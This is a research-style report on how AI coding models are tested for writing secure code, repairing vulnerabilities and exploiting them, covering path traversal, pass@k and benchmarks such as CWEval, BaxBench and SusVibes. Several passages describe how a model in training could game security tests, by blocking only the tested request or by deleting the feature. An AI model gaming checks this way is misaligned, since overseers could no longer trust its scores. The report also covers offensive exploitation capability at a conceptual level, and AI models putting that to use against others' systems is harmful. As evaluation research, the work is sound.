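# Training and Testing AI Models to Write Secure Code and to Find or Exploit Vulnerabilities

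## Secure code, vulnerabilities and exploits: what a reader needs to know first

An AI coding model is a language model that reads, writes and edits computer programs. The programs it writes can contain vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let someone do something the software is supposed to prevent, such as reading another customer's files. It can also search other people's software for vulnerabilities, and fix the ones it finds or use them in attacks. Companies that build coding models train and test them for all of these tasks. Much of what a model must know to fix a program also helps it break into one, so a company that tries to make a model better at fixing software may also make it better at attacking software.

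### A file server with a path-traversal flaw

*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) contrasts attack with defence using the example of a file server, a program that lets a firm's customers download documents over a network. The server keeps its documents in one shared directory. A customer's request includes a file name, and a handler (the piece of the program that answers one kind of request) joins that name to the directory's path and opens the file it finds there. This works for a name like "prices.pdf". But most operating systems read "../" as an instruction to go up one directory. If the handler does not check the name, a request can use "../" to leave the shared directory and fetch a file from elsewhere on the machine, perhaps the one that stores its passwords.

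Programmers call this flaw path traversal. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue that the non-profit MITRE Corporation maintains, lists it as *CWE-22*. The entry rates the likelihood of exploitation as high and lists reading, overwriting and deleting files among the possible consequences.

MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* defines a weakness as a general condition and a vulnerability as a specific instance of it in a specific product. CWE lists types of weakness, 956 of them in MITRE's *CWE List Version 5.0*, and the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list (CVE) covers individual known vulnerabilities. Path traversal is CWE-22, while the flaw in this one server could receive its own CVE number once somebody had reported it. Path traversal is an old weakness but still common. It came sixth in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025),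 which ranks weaknesses by a combination of how often they appear in CVE records and how severe the results are.

### Writing, finding, repairing, exploiting

Writing secure code means getting the request handler right from the start. A customer who asks a model for a file server probably won't mention attackers, so the model has to include a check on file paths without being asked. MITRE recommends resolving any ".." sequences and symbolic links in a path before validating it, so that the handler can refuse anything outside the shared directory. It also suggests giving each document a number and accepting only those numbers.

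To find a vulnerability, a model has to read or run an existing server and notice which handler lacks a required check. It can support the finding with a proof-of-concept input, which triggers the vulnerability (for example, by crashing the program) but is not yet an attack.

Repairing a vulnerability is often harder than it looks. MITRE gives the example of a program that removes only the first "../" from a file name, so a name containing more than one can still lead outside the intended directory. A server may also have separate handlers for downloads, previews and archives, each building its own path. An attacker needs only one unprotected handler. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues point out that the defender must find and fix every one, and cannot simply switch off downloads, because the server exists to provide them.

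An exploit is an input or program that uses a vulnerability to cause a concrete harm. On the file server, going from trigger to exploit takes almost no extra work, because the request that triggers the flaw also returns the file. In other software it can take a great deal. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gives a model an input that triggers a known flaw, typically an error in how a program uses memory, and asks it to extend that input until it runs code without permission. The model must work out how the program arranges its memory while running, gain control step by step, and get past protections designed to prevent such attacks. A model could be good at finding such flaws and poor at exploiting them, so it makes sense to measure the two skills separately.

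Both criminals and defenders write exploits. Defenders use them to judge how serious a flaw is, decide what to patch first and check whether a protection works.

### Why an attack is easier to check than a defence

A tester can check a model's claim that it has broken into the file server by hiding a random string, called a "flag", in a file outside the shared directory. If the model returns the string, it has reached a file outside that directory. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues call offensive success "self-certifying" for this reason.

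A captured flag proves that the server is insecure, but it can overstate the model's skill, because the model might have used a different, easier flaw or copied a published exploit. Wang and colleagues therefore have another AI model examine the record of the attempt and judge whether it used the intended vulnerability.

Suppose the model reports that it has repaired the server, and the server then refuses the tester's old malicious request. This shows only that this request to this handler now fails. The preview handler may still be vulnerable, as may a differently spelled path. Dijkstra argued in his 1972 lecture *The Humble Programmer* that testing can show the presence of bugs but is "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence". *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) extends this point from bugs to security as a whole. People can see that a system is insecure when it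 fails, but if it has not failed, no observation can tell them whether it is secure or has not yet faced the right attack.

Dijkstra's remedy was for programmers to develop a mathematical proof together with the program. This would help with the file server, because a proof can cover every possible file name at once. But Herley cautions that every such proof starts from assumptions about what an attacker can do. A proof about file names might assume that nobody can place a link in the shared directory that points outside it. If an attacker can, the server will leak files even though the proof is valid. Proof makes the problem much smaller, but someone still has to work out what needs to be proved.

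In practice testers combine partial checks:

- A functional test checks that the program does what it was asked to do. Here it requests "prices.pdf" and compares the result with the original.
- A security test runs the program and checks that a given attack on it fails.
- A static analyser, such as CodeQL, looks for weaknesses by reading the code without running it. It can follow a file name from the incoming request to the command that opens the file, and warn if no check stands between them.

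The static analyser can check handlers that nobody wrote a test for, but it may also warn about safe code. MITRE notes that static analysis can find problems in code but not in design. For example, if the firm's mistake was to put confidential contracts in the shared directory, the server's code may contain no errors.

A model can pass every security test for path traversal by deleting the download feature, or pass every functional test by leaving the server unchanged. The joint pass rate, the share of answers that pass both kinds of test, is therefore more informative than either pass rate alone.

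### How a coding model is made, and where security comes in

Pre-training is the first stage of training and uses the most data. The model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one, in a large body of text and code. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) reports using 15.5 trillion tokens for one large open model. This data includes security material even if developers don't seek it out, because public code contains both vulnerabilities and programmers' later fixes. Codex, an OpenAI model family, is an early and well-documented example. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) describe training it on Python files from 54 million public repositories. They cut the data from 179 gigabytes to 159 by removing files that looked machine-generated, had very long lines or contained few letters and digits, but they did not filter the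 code for safety.

Many developers then add mid-training, a shorter round of the same prediction task on more carefully chosen material. This is a natural point to add or exclude security manuals and descriptions of known vulnerabilities. Developers then fine-tune the model on example requests paired with good answers. An example might pair a request for a file server with handlers that check file paths, or a flawed handler with a corrected version.

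In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program gives each attempt a score called the reward, and the training process adjusts the model towards the answers that scored higher. The tasks can come from any field where a program can compute a score, including security.

Cyber training here means training a model on security tasks or security data rather than general programming. A developer can do it at one or more stages of training. The Alibaba Security AGI Lab's *XekRung Technical Report* (2026) describes a model built for security work, whose training includes continued pre-training (much the same as mid-training), fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

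In reinforcement learning, exploitation is easier to reward properly than repair, other things being equal, because success is easier to check. To reward exploitation, a developer hides a flag and gives the model one point for returning it, which takes a few lines of code to score. To reward repair, the developer needs an attack for each vulnerable handler and a functional test for each feature worth keeping, and training can teach the model to take advantage of any gap in those tests. If the security test sends only one malicious request, for example, a model can earn full marks by blocking only that request.

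Exploitation can be hard to learn even though attacks are easy to score. If a model never captures the flag, every attempt scores zero and the training process has nothing to build on. Easy scoring also helps defence, since an exploit that works on the unrepaired server can serve as a security test for the repaired one. Such tests are useful for training a model to repair software, but they make exploits part of the training process.

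### Agents, attempts and pass@k

Current models mostly do this work as agents, which means they work in steps and use tools such as a command line. A program called a harness passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the results, so an agent's score depends on both the model and the harness.

Models vary from one try to the next, and testers usually let them try a task several times. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Running exactly k attempts and looking for a success gives a noisy answer, so Chen and colleagues make a larger number of attempts, n, count the successes, c, and calculate:

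pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The fraction is the share of k-item selections that contain no success, so subtracting it from one gives the share with at least one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains the formula the same way.

If a model makes four attempts to repair the file server and succeeds once, then n = 4 and c = 1. For k = 1, the formula gives 1 − 3/4, or 25%. For k = 2, there are six possible pairs of attempts, and three of them contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%. For k = 4, the only possible selection includes the success, so pass@4 is 100%. Chen and colleagues show that it is biased to instead treat the 25% as the true success rate and compute the chance of at least one success in two tries, which here gives 1 − 0.75², or about 44%. A benchmark's overall score is the average over its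 tasks.

The same pass@k score of 100% can mean different things for attack and for defence, because pass@k assumes that somebody can tell which attempt succeeded. One of the models that Chen and colleagues tested solved 37.7% of a set of programming problems with a single attempt. With 100 attempts, it solved 77.5% when they used the problems' own tests to pick out a correct one. When they instead picked the attempt to which the model had assigned the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%, so most of the benefit of retrying came from having the tests.

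An attacker can tell whether an attempt worked, because the attacker either obtains the file or does not. Failed attempts on a live server may alert its owner, but an attacker who can get a copy of the software can practice in private. A customer who asks for a secure file server has no equivalent way to tell which of four candidate programs are safe. For secure coding, pass@1 is therefore usually closer to ordinary use, while for exploitation a high pass@k can be a concern even when pass@1 is low.

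### Can training raise one ability without the others?

It is unclear whether a developer can improve a model's secure coding and repair without improving its ability to exploit vulnerabilities to the same degree. Some separation seems possible, since a model can learn to check every path before opening a file without learning how to take control of a program's memory. But the abilities may also improve together, because attackers and defenders do the same work to find an unprotected handler, and a model that has become better at programming in general has probably become better at programming exploits.

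An experiment that measures only whether a model writes safer code after training cannot show whether the training also made it better at exploiting vulnerabilities. Researchers also need to test exploitation in the same model, before and after the same training. A ten-point gain on a repair test and a ten-point gain on an exploitation test cannot be treated as equal gains in ability, because one test may have easier tasks. Comparing the model with a second one that had different training is more informative than either score alone.

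Developers can also control what users get from a model without changing what it can do. A safeguard is a measure around a released model, such as a classifier that detects and blocks some requests. Verified access gives vetted security workers abilities that the developer blocks for everyone else. The less training can separate defensive abilities from offensive ones, the more developers must rely on these controls. The controls are hard to apply because a request to find the unprotected handler in a file server looks much the same whether it comes from the server's owner or a thief.

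## Tests that scan generated code for known weaknesses

The oldest way to test whether a model writes secure code is to scan the code for known weaknesses without attacking it. Testers write programming tasks in which a careless answer would contain a particular weakness, run a static analyser over the model's code, and report the share of answers in which the analyser finds nothing. This is still the usual method. *TOSSS* (Damie, Makhanu and colleagues, 2026) compares 15 benchmarks of secure coding, ten of which use a static analyser.

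### From Copilot to CyberSecEval

In June 2021, GitHub released Copilot, a tool that ran on Codex models and suggested code as a programmer typed. Two months later, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) published *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, the first systematic study of how secure its suggestions were. They took MITRE's list of that year's 25 most dangerous weaknesses and wrote three short, unfinished programs for each weakness they could test this way. In their example, Copilot supplies the database query for a half-written login page. The unfinished programs contained no flaws, so any flaw in a completed program came from what Copilot added.

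Pearce and colleagues asked Copilot for up to 25 ways to complete each program. They used a script to correct trivial errors, such as a missing brace, and discarded any program that still would not compile. They then used CodeQL to check each program for the one weakness that its task made likely, and read the code when CodeQL could not detect that weakness reliably. They counted a program as vulnerable only if it definitely contained the weakness. They also varied the wording of one database task and tested Copilot on Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. In total, they wrote 89 scenarios and obtained 1,689 programs, about 40% of which were vulnerable.

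That 40% applies only to tasks that the researchers chose because a flaw was likely, though it is often quoted as if it described everything Copilot wrote. Ordinary programming includes many tasks where none of these weaknesses can arise. But the method undercounts flaws within each program, because it checks for one weakness at a time. Pearce and colleagues show this with a few lines of C that read the number of items in a shopping list from the user and allocate memory for that many without checking the number. Four CWE entries apply to the missing check, and a negative number causes a fifth problem.

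Meta automated much of this procedure in *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023), whose test cases come from open-source projects. It gives models either the beginning of a piece of code to continue or a plain-language request for a program. The first version tested seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama and GPT families. The main result, according to *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), was that the more capable models suggested insecure code more often. This may partly reflect the method, since a weak model that writes half a function gives the analyser less code to flag.

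### Veracode's series

The longest series still running belongs to Veracode, which sells code-scanning tools. It began in July 2025 and has covered more than 100 models. Each task in Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) is a single function with part of its body replaced by a comment describing what the missing code should do. The prompt does not mention security. The report has 80 tasks, five for each combination of four weaknesses and four programming languages. Veracode compiles each answer and runs its own analyser on it.

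Veracode chose weaknesses that its analyser detects accurately and for which both a safe and an unsafe answer would fit the request. It left out mishandled file paths because the paths that should be allowed depend on the application, and the model is given only one function. The test would therefore not cover the flaw in the file server from the previous section.

The table below gives the percentage of answers without each weakness. The 2025 figures come from ITPro's *Researchers tested over 100 leading AI models on coding tasks*, and the October 2026 figures come from Vonk's *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (2026).

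| Weakness | What goes wrong | 2025 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | The program uses a broken or risky algorithm | 85.6 | 86.7 | 87.4 |
| SQL injection | A user's text becomes part of a database command | 80.4 | 82.5 | 83.7 |
| Cross-site scripting | Untrusted text enters a web page, where a browser may run it as code | 13.5 | 15.4 | 18 |
| Log injection | A user's text enters a log unfiltered, so an attacker can forge entries | 12 | 12.4 | 12.6 |

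In July 2026 the average security pass rate was 56%, compared with 55% in the first report. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 68%, and six of the 11 newest models scored between 50% and 53%. Almost all of their code compiled. Models that reason at length before answering averaged 56%, and the others averaged 51%. Size made little difference (53% for models with more than 100 billion parameters, 51% for those with fewer than 20 billion), and models specialised for coding scored one point lower than general ones.

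A model that always handled cryptography and database queries safely but always got the other two weaknesses wrong would score exactly 50%. Many models come close to that pattern, so the average depends heavily on which weaknesses Veracode picked. The same models would have averaged far higher on a test with three easy weaknesses and one hard one.

Veracode's explanation for the split is that the two easy weaknesses are local. A parameterised query, which sends the database command and the user's data separately, is safe wherever the data came from, so a model can learn to use one every time. To prevent log injection, a program has to clean the text that users control, so the model has to identify that text. Veracode calls this an architectural limitation that more training data will not solve. Its test can't establish that, because a model that receives a single function can't trace data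 through the rest of the application. A skilled programmer with the same fragment would also have to guess. Veracode notes that it tested models without tools, and an agent that can open the other files might do better.

The low scores in Java are harder to explain. Models averaged 30% in Java, against 57% in JavaScript, 58% in C# and 63% in Python, although the tasks cover the same four weaknesses in each language. Java is also the only language with a clear upward trend. Veracode suggests that Java scores may just be catching up with the others, and could stop improving once they do.

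### The autumn 2026 update

On 29 October Veracode (2026) announced the first meaningful gain since the series began. The average had risen to 62%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol shared first place at 73%. That is one point above the 72% that Veracode (2025) had reported for GPT-5 Mini a year earlier on the same 80-task benchmark, although Veracode presented it as breaking a previous high of 68%. Each task is worth 1.25 points, so the difference is less than one task. The lowest scores did not improve either. They were between 44% and 50% in October, while no model in July's table scored below 50%.

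The July and October averages also cover different sets of models. Veracode tested 11 models in July and 18 in October, so some of the rise could come from adding stronger models, as Vonk points out. Vonk also found that the published numbers seem inconsistent. The 18 models' scores average 62%, but the rates for the four weaknesses average about 50%, and Veracode does not explain the difference.

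July's figures suggest an explanation. The 11 scores in that table average 56%, which Veracode describes as a figure for more than 100 models, but the rates by weakness average only 49%. Each weakness accounts for 20 of the 80 tasks, so unequal weighting can't explain the gap. Veracode most likely calculates the headline figure from the newest models and the rates by weakness from every model since the start. If so, the table above hides most of the recent change. To lift an average over 100 or so older models from 15% to 18%, the 18 newer ones would have to avoid cross-site scripting about a third of the time, roughly double the old rate. By the same calculation, they would still avoid log injection less than 15% of the time. In that case, the gain is probably real, and cross-site scripting accounts for a good part of it.

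It is less clear what the models have learned. Avoiding cross-site scripting often requires only a command that inserts text into a page as plain text, which modern web frameworks do by default. Vonk reports that Chris Wysopal of Veracode said a model needs to identify which inputs come from users and where they go, and that the gains do not yet prove that models can do this.

Veracode has a commercial interest in these results. The same update concludes that a mid-priced model combined with Veracode's scanner is safer than a top model whose code nobody checks. The measurements may still be accurate, and the July report explains its method in some detail, but a comparable series from an organisation with nothing to sell would be very useful.

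The closest comparison to Veracode's results is a single study funded by Checkmarx, a competing application security company. Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report tested four models on 200 tasks from two established benchmarks. Checkmarx said that it did not design the tests or influence the conclusions. All four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, were also in Veracode's July table. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the models solved between 83% and 95% of the tasks, but only 24% to 36% of their answers both worked and avoided the intended flaw. That second range is well below Veracode's rates. Because the tasks differ and Kabanov also required the code to work, comparing the results can't show which are closer to everyday programming. Both sets of results show that current models often write insecure code when the task makes it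 easy.

### Choosing between two versions

In the TOSSS benchmark, Damie and colleagues show a model two versions of the same function and ask which one it prefers, rather than using a scanner. The versions come from real software, before and after programmers fixed a vulnerability on the CVE list. In one pair, from the networking program MiniUPnP, a function that copies a network address could crash the program if there was no address to copy. The fixed version adds a check for this.

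The score is the share of pairs in which the model picks the repaired version, so guessing gives about 0.5. Damie and colleagues tested 14 models on 500 pairs in C or C++ and 500 in Java, once without mentioning security and once asking for the more secure version. Scores ranged from 0.48, for Mistral Large 2512, to 0.89, for Kimi K2.5 with the security request. With 500 pairs, a score of 0.48 is within the range expected from guessing.

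A model that writes a vulnerable function may lack the knowledge to write a secure one, or may have it but fail to use it. Writing tests can't distinguish these cases. Asking the model to choose between a secure and a vulnerable version distinguishes them better, because the model only has to recognise the secure one. The strongest models chose it in more than 85% of the C and C++ pairs when the prompt didn't mention security. Asking for the secure version raised the average score by only 0.02 or 0.03, which suggests that most models were already using the knowledge they had. However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 0.74 to 0.83 on Java, and Codestral 2508, a coding model, did worse in both languages.

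TOSSS also differs from Veracode's series on Java. The average Java score without a security request was 0.74, almost the same as the 0.76 for C and C++. Veracode's low Java scores may therefore have more to do with its particular tasks than with a general ignorance of Java security, though TOSSS has no Python or JavaScript pairs to compare. The two tests agree on specialised models, as both coding models in TOSSS came in the bottom four.

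Damie and colleagues argue that a model that can't pick out the secure version of a piece of code is unlikely to write one. This seems too strong, because a model could use parameterised queries out of habit and still fail to spot a subtle memory error in a function somebody else wrote. There is even less reason to infer that a model that picks out the secure version can also write it. Many security fixes add a check, as the one in MiniUPnP does, so a model could score well by preferring whichever version has more checks. It may also have seen the repaired code in training, since the fixes are public. Including pairs in which the extra check is harmless but useless would help to rule out the first explanation.

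### What a scan can and can't establish

Scanning is an inexpensive way to compare models. A tester can give every new model the same tasks and use the same analyser, so the analyser's errors affect all the models in a similar way. Veracode used this approach to show that models came to write code that compiles routinely, while the security of that code hardly improved. Comparisons between studies are much less reliable. Pearce and colleagues found about 40% of programs vulnerable in 2021, and Veracode found about 44% in July 2026, but the two tests used different tasks and analysers and covered different weaknesses, so the figures do not show whether models improved.

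An absolute rate also depends on what the analyser can detect. Veracode tested only for weaknesses that its product finds reliably, which makes the results more trustworthy but excludes weaknesses that depend on how several parts of an application fit together. Even within those limits, the analyser can in principle warn about a path that the program never follows, because it tracks data between functions but ignores the order in which statements run and which branch the program takes. CodeQL also misses flaws, which matters more when developers use it to score answers in training.

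A finding also doesn't mean that an attacker could exploit the flaw. Pearce and colleagues deliberately did not assess exploitability, because it depends on who the attacker is and what they can reach. A log injection flaw therefore counts the same in a script that only its author runs as it does in a bank's website.

Finally, a scan does not show whether the code works. Beyond the scan, Veracode checks only that the code compiles, so a database function that never sends its query would pass. Veracode read a small sample of answers and found such cases extremely rare, but those models had no incentive to avoid the task. A model would have that incentive if its developer rewarded only clean scans in training.

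## Tests that run generated code for function and security

A program that does nothing will usually pass a security scan. Testers therefore run both functional and security tests on each program and report the share that pass both. These joint tests take more work to build than scans, because somebody has to write checks for every task, but they come closer to measuring what people want from a program.

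### How a joint test works

*CWEVAL* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a function that redirects visitors to a website. The function takes a web address and a domain, such as "example.com", and returns the address if it belongs to the domain or the domain's home page if it doesn't. A carelessly written version checks only that the host name in the address ends in "example.com", so it also accepts "attack-example.com", which belongs to somebody else.

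The model receives a specification with the function's name, its inputs and outputs, a short description and a few examples. Peng and colleagues set three rules for this specification. The task must involve something that security depends on, in this case an address supplied by a user. The wording must not hint at the danger, even through a variable name that contains the word "safe". The task must also be clear enough for a model with no security training to write working code, because otherwise a failed functional test might only mean that the model misunderstood the request.

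The functional test gives the code an address at "music.example.com" and checks that the code returns it unchanged. The security test gives it the look-alike address and checks that it returns the home page. For other weaknesses, the security test may measure how long the program runs, or check whether it accessed memory or data it should not have. Peng and colleagues also write two reference answers for each task, one that passes all the tests and one that works but fails the security test. These confirm that the task can be solved both securely and insecurely.

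Testers usually run all this in a container, a sealed-off environment with its own files, so that a successful attack can't damage the tester's machine and every answer runs from the same starting state.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers to the request for a file server from the first section, with these results:

| | Passes the security tests | Fails the security tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
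| Works | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Does not work | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The model scores 80% for function, 60% for security and 45% for both. Given the first two scores, the third could have been anywhere from 40% to 60%.

Some studies instead report the share of working answers that are secure, here 45 out of 80, or 56%. That figure can mislead because it can rise even when the model produces no more answers that are both working and secure. If 20 of the insecure but working answers stopped working, it would rise to 45 out of 60, or 75%.

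### From single functions to whole applications

SecCodePLT, from 2024, was an early, partial version of this kind of test. *DUALGAUGE* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares 14 benchmarks and gives SecCodePLT only partial credit for running security tests, running functional tests and pairing the two on the same task. CWEval gets full credit for all three. CWEval has 119 tasks in five programming languages and covers 31 types of weakness. With one attempt per task, GPT-4o mini wrote working code for 79.8% of the tasks and code that was both working and secure for 47.9%. The other four models in the main comparison showed similar gaps.

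Peng and colleagues also checked how well scanners do on such code. They reran the CyberSecEval benchmark's analyser on 1,916 samples that the benchmark lists as vulnerable, and it flagged only 562, because many samples are fragments that it can't process. For the redirect function, they show two insecure versions that CodeQL misses and one that it flags but they call secure. CodeQL's warning was correct, because that version only checks how the last two parts of the host name end and so would also accept "attack-example.com". Their own benchmark's security test would have caught the mistake.

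BaxBench tests whole back ends, the parts of web applications that run on a server, rather than single functions. Its 392 tasks pair each of 28 scenarios with each of 14 frameworks. *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) explains that the tests and exploits send requests to the running application, so the same exploit works whatever language the model used. A test for path traversal, for example, can hide a flag on the server for the exploit to retrieve.

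When BaxBench appeared in 2025, the best model, OpenAI's o1, wrote working code for 62% of the tasks. On average, exploits succeeded against about half of each model's working programs. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) gives leaderboard figures from 4 October 2026. Claude Opus 4.5, by then no longer Anthropic's newest model, wrote working code for 86.2% of the tasks and code that was also secure for 56.1%, so exploits succeeded against about 35% of its working programs.

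BaxBench is expensive to extend because experts wrote every exploit by hand. Von Arx and colleagues have a language model write the scenarios, tests and exploits instead. Their system keeps an exploit only if it succeeds against a vulnerable version of an application and fails against a patched one. A new scenario costs less than $4 and takes a person about 15 minutes to verify, while building one by hand takes three hours. They used the system to make 40 new scenarios at three levels of difficulty. The hardest level challenges even the best models they tested.

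DualGauge gives the model only a plain-language description of each task, with no code, function names or framework. *DUALGUAGE* (Pathak, 2025) describes the first version, which has 287 tasks covering 119 types of weakness, with an average of 6.5 functional and 6.6 security tests per task. An answer has to pass all of its task's tests. GPT-5 at medium effort passed every functional test on 45.42% of the tasks and every test of both kinds on 5.99%, the highest joint score in the study. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 39.15% and 2.85%.

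DualGauge also uses language models to decide whether a program passed a security test. Patir and colleagues defend this with an example in which two programs return the same empty result for a malicious file path. One rejects the path, while the other tries to open it and finds nothing there. Comparing outputs can't distinguish the two, so the models are also given a record of what each program did. Planting a file for the attack to find, as BaxBench-style tests do, would be simpler in this case, but it is harder to find an equivalent for every weakness.

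*SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark whose final score is meant to reflect what an attack would cost a company. Its 98 cases come from past vulnerabilities in Alibaba's internal software. A model either writes a function inside a complete project or repairs a flawed one, with or without a hint about security. It gets up to three chances to correct code that fails the functional tests, and only code that passes them goes on to the security tests. A panel of language models votes on weaknesses that are hard to test by running the code, such as passwords written into a program.

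The overall score counts critical cases four times, high-severity cases twice and medium ones once, and gives versions without hints four times the weight of those with hints. With 34 critical, 49 high and 15 medium cases, a model that solved all the critical cases and no others would score 55%, compared with 35% if all cases counted equally. The score also combines writing and repair, so the separate results for each kind of task are a better guide to how safely a model writes new code.

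Even functional tests written by experts can reject correct code. One published SecCodeBench-V2 example asks for a function that measures a server's response time. Its test fails any answer that reports more than 10 milliseconds for a public server run by Alibaba, so a correct program could fail because the test was run too far from that server.

### Agents in real repositories

Most professional programming involves changing existing software, so several benchmarks have a model work in a repository, the full collection of a project's files. SecRepoBench has the model fill in missing code, then runs functional and security tests on the result. SecureAgentBench, since renamed SecureVibeBench, recreates the situations in which programmers introduced vulnerabilities.

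SusVibes has produced the longest series of results. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, drew its 186 tasks from 100 repositories, covering 79 types of weakness. Each task asks an agent to write a feature whose code once contained a vulnerability, and the security tests come from the fix for that vulnerability. Claude 4 Sonnet in the SWE-Agent harness solved 11.8% of the tasks both correctly and securely. Of the agents' working solutions, 79.3% were insecure. Zhao and colleagues intend the task descriptions to contain no security guidance, but the sample they present asks for "a secure repo cloning method", which would break CWEval's rule against hints.

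Endor Labs, a software security company, runs a public leaderboard on an extended set of 200 SusVibes tasks. The company tells agents to follow security best practices but does not mention the old vulnerability. In March 2026, its *Is AI coding safe?* ranked OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.4 first, with a joint score of 17.3%. By late April, its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* ranked the Cursor agent with GPT-5.5 first, with 24.0%. Compagna (2026), in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*, reports 37.4% for Claude Code with Claude Fable 5.1 in September.

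Codex with GPT-5.4 scored 17.3% in March, and the same pairing scored 21.8% on the April leaderboard, so part of the early rise may come from changes in scoring or variation between runs. The later gain looks more substantial, because about 28% of the leading agent's working solutions were secure in both March and April, and about 43% were in September. Compagna calls progress on security slow, which seems too harsh given that the leading score doubled in six months, though most solutions still failed.

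One of Fable 5.1's successes shows why testing on repositories is useful. Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices, had once let anyone on the network read its error log. The agent had to restore the feature for reading the log. Before writing anything, it read the project's login and file-serving code and noticed that files served in the obvious way skip the login check. A model that sees only one function, as in Veracode's test, could not discover this.

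The July 2026 study that Checkmarx funded, described in the previous section, used SusVibes along with CyberSecEval. Lagonsin reports that 24% to 36% of all answers were both working and secure, but Checkmarx's *Capability Without Security* describes that figure as the share of working code that was secure. In that case, the share of all answers that were both working and secure would be roughly 20% to 34%. The four models in this study solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, compared with 44% to 61% for an earlier generation, so on either reading the newer models produce much more code that works but is insecure.

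### What a security reminder changes

Testers can ask for secure code and see what happens. BaxBench publishes results for three prompts. The first doesn't mention security, the second asks the model to follow security best practices, and the third, called the oracle reminder, names the weaknesses that the exploits will target. These are the October 2026 leaderboard figures for Claude Opus 4.5, as Farinha reports them, with the last column calculated from the other two:

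| Prompt | Works (%) | Works and is secure (%) | Secure share of working code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 86.2 | 56.1 | 65 |
| General reminder | 84.7 | 66.1 | 78 |
| Oracle reminder | 80.9 | 68.6 | 85 |

The general reminder raises the joint rate by ten points and lowers the share of working code by only 1.5 points. The oracle reminder, which names the weaknesses, makes the working code safer still but breaks more programs, and the joint rate rises by only another 2.5 points. BaxBench describes the oracle reminder as unrealistic because a programmer who could list every weakness in advance would have little need for the test.

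Reminders did less for the older models in CWEval. A sentence asking for code without vulnerabilities raised Claude 3.5 Haiku's joint rate from 43.2% to 47.1% but lowered its rate of working code by about two points. With the same reminder, Llama 3.1 70B's rate of working code fell by six points and its joint rate fell from 39.6% to 36.9%. In the Checkmarx-funded study, a general reminder added one to eight points on the repository tasks. Telling the models to reason harder halved the number of working solutions and did not improve security.

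In the same study, adding extra steps worked better. When the models first had to write a threat model (a list of who might attack the program and how), between 43% and 49% of answers were working and secure. A separate security review after the code was written raised this to between 47% and 56%, but used four or five times as much computing as writing the code alone. In several cases, a model described the right defence in its planning notes and then wrote code without it.

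These results suggest that models often fail to apply what they have learned about a weakness when they write code. This fits the TOSSS finding that strong models can usually pick the secure version of a function. The results also suggest that the content of the hint matters. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) describes BRACE, a method in which a language model identifies each task's likely risks and adds them to the prompt. On BaxBench, BRACE gave the best balance of function and security among the methods compared, again with a modest loss of working code. On a separate set of Python tasks, one model wrote safe code 90.8% of the time with BRACE's hints and 40.1% with hints about randomly chosen weaknesses.

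Some of the drop in working code that reminders cause may be an artefact of the tests. Farinha gave models a list of security requirements for each task, taken from a manual he wrote. On 28 BaxBench tasks, the share of Claude Opus 4.5's working programs that were secure rose from 65% to 86%. But the number of working programs fell from 26 to 21, so the number that were both working and secure rose only from 17 to 18. As in the worked example above, the share rose mostly because insecure programs stopped working.

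Farinha looked at the six programs that had worked before and now failed. Two contained ordinary mistakes, and the other four were stricter than the functional tests allowed. One, for example, required passwords of at least eight characters, while the test logged in with "pass1". It seems unfair to count that as a failure. Another rejected a request because it contained a field the specification did not mention, and a strict rule like that could break real customers' software too.

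In a separate run with Claude Opus 4.7 as an agent, Farinha replaced the weak test passwords and similar values with ones that follow published standards. In one framework, the agent then wrote 20 working and secure programs out of 28 with the requirements, compared with 17 without them. In another, the requirements made no difference. He chose these changes after seeing the results, and neither framework showed a statistically significant difference. The experiment supports fixing the tests more strongly than it supports using the manual.

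### Why the scores differ so much

Much of the difference between a joint rate of 6% in one benchmark and 56% in another comes from how the benchmarks work rather than from how dangerous AI-written code is.

Task difficulty partly explains why results differ between benchmarks, though bigger tasks aren't always harder. On BaxBench, 86% of the entire applications Claude Opus 4.5 writes work, while GPT-5 at medium effort passes all the functional tests on only 39% of the short Python tasks in DualGauge's revised version. BaxBench specifies every request and response, whereas DualGauge leaves the model to guess the form of the output. Patir and colleagues examined 15 functional failures of models working without an agent and found that 14 had the wrong form of output rather than a wrong calculation. Such a program doesn't count towards the joint rate, even if it is secure.

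Whether a program passes also depends on how many attacks the benchmark tries. BaxBench runs between one and four security tests per scenario, and DualGauge runs about six per task. In the revised DualGauge, GPT-5 passed 72.7% of the individual security tests in Python, but it passed every security test for a task on only 34.5% of the tasks. Patir and colleagues found that nine of the ten input-checking failures they examined did contain a check, but it didn't cover the attack. Some of these programs would have passed a benchmark with fewer attacks. Von Arx and colleagues found that, on BaxBench's scenarios, their generated exploits caught insecure programs that the experts' exploits had missed.

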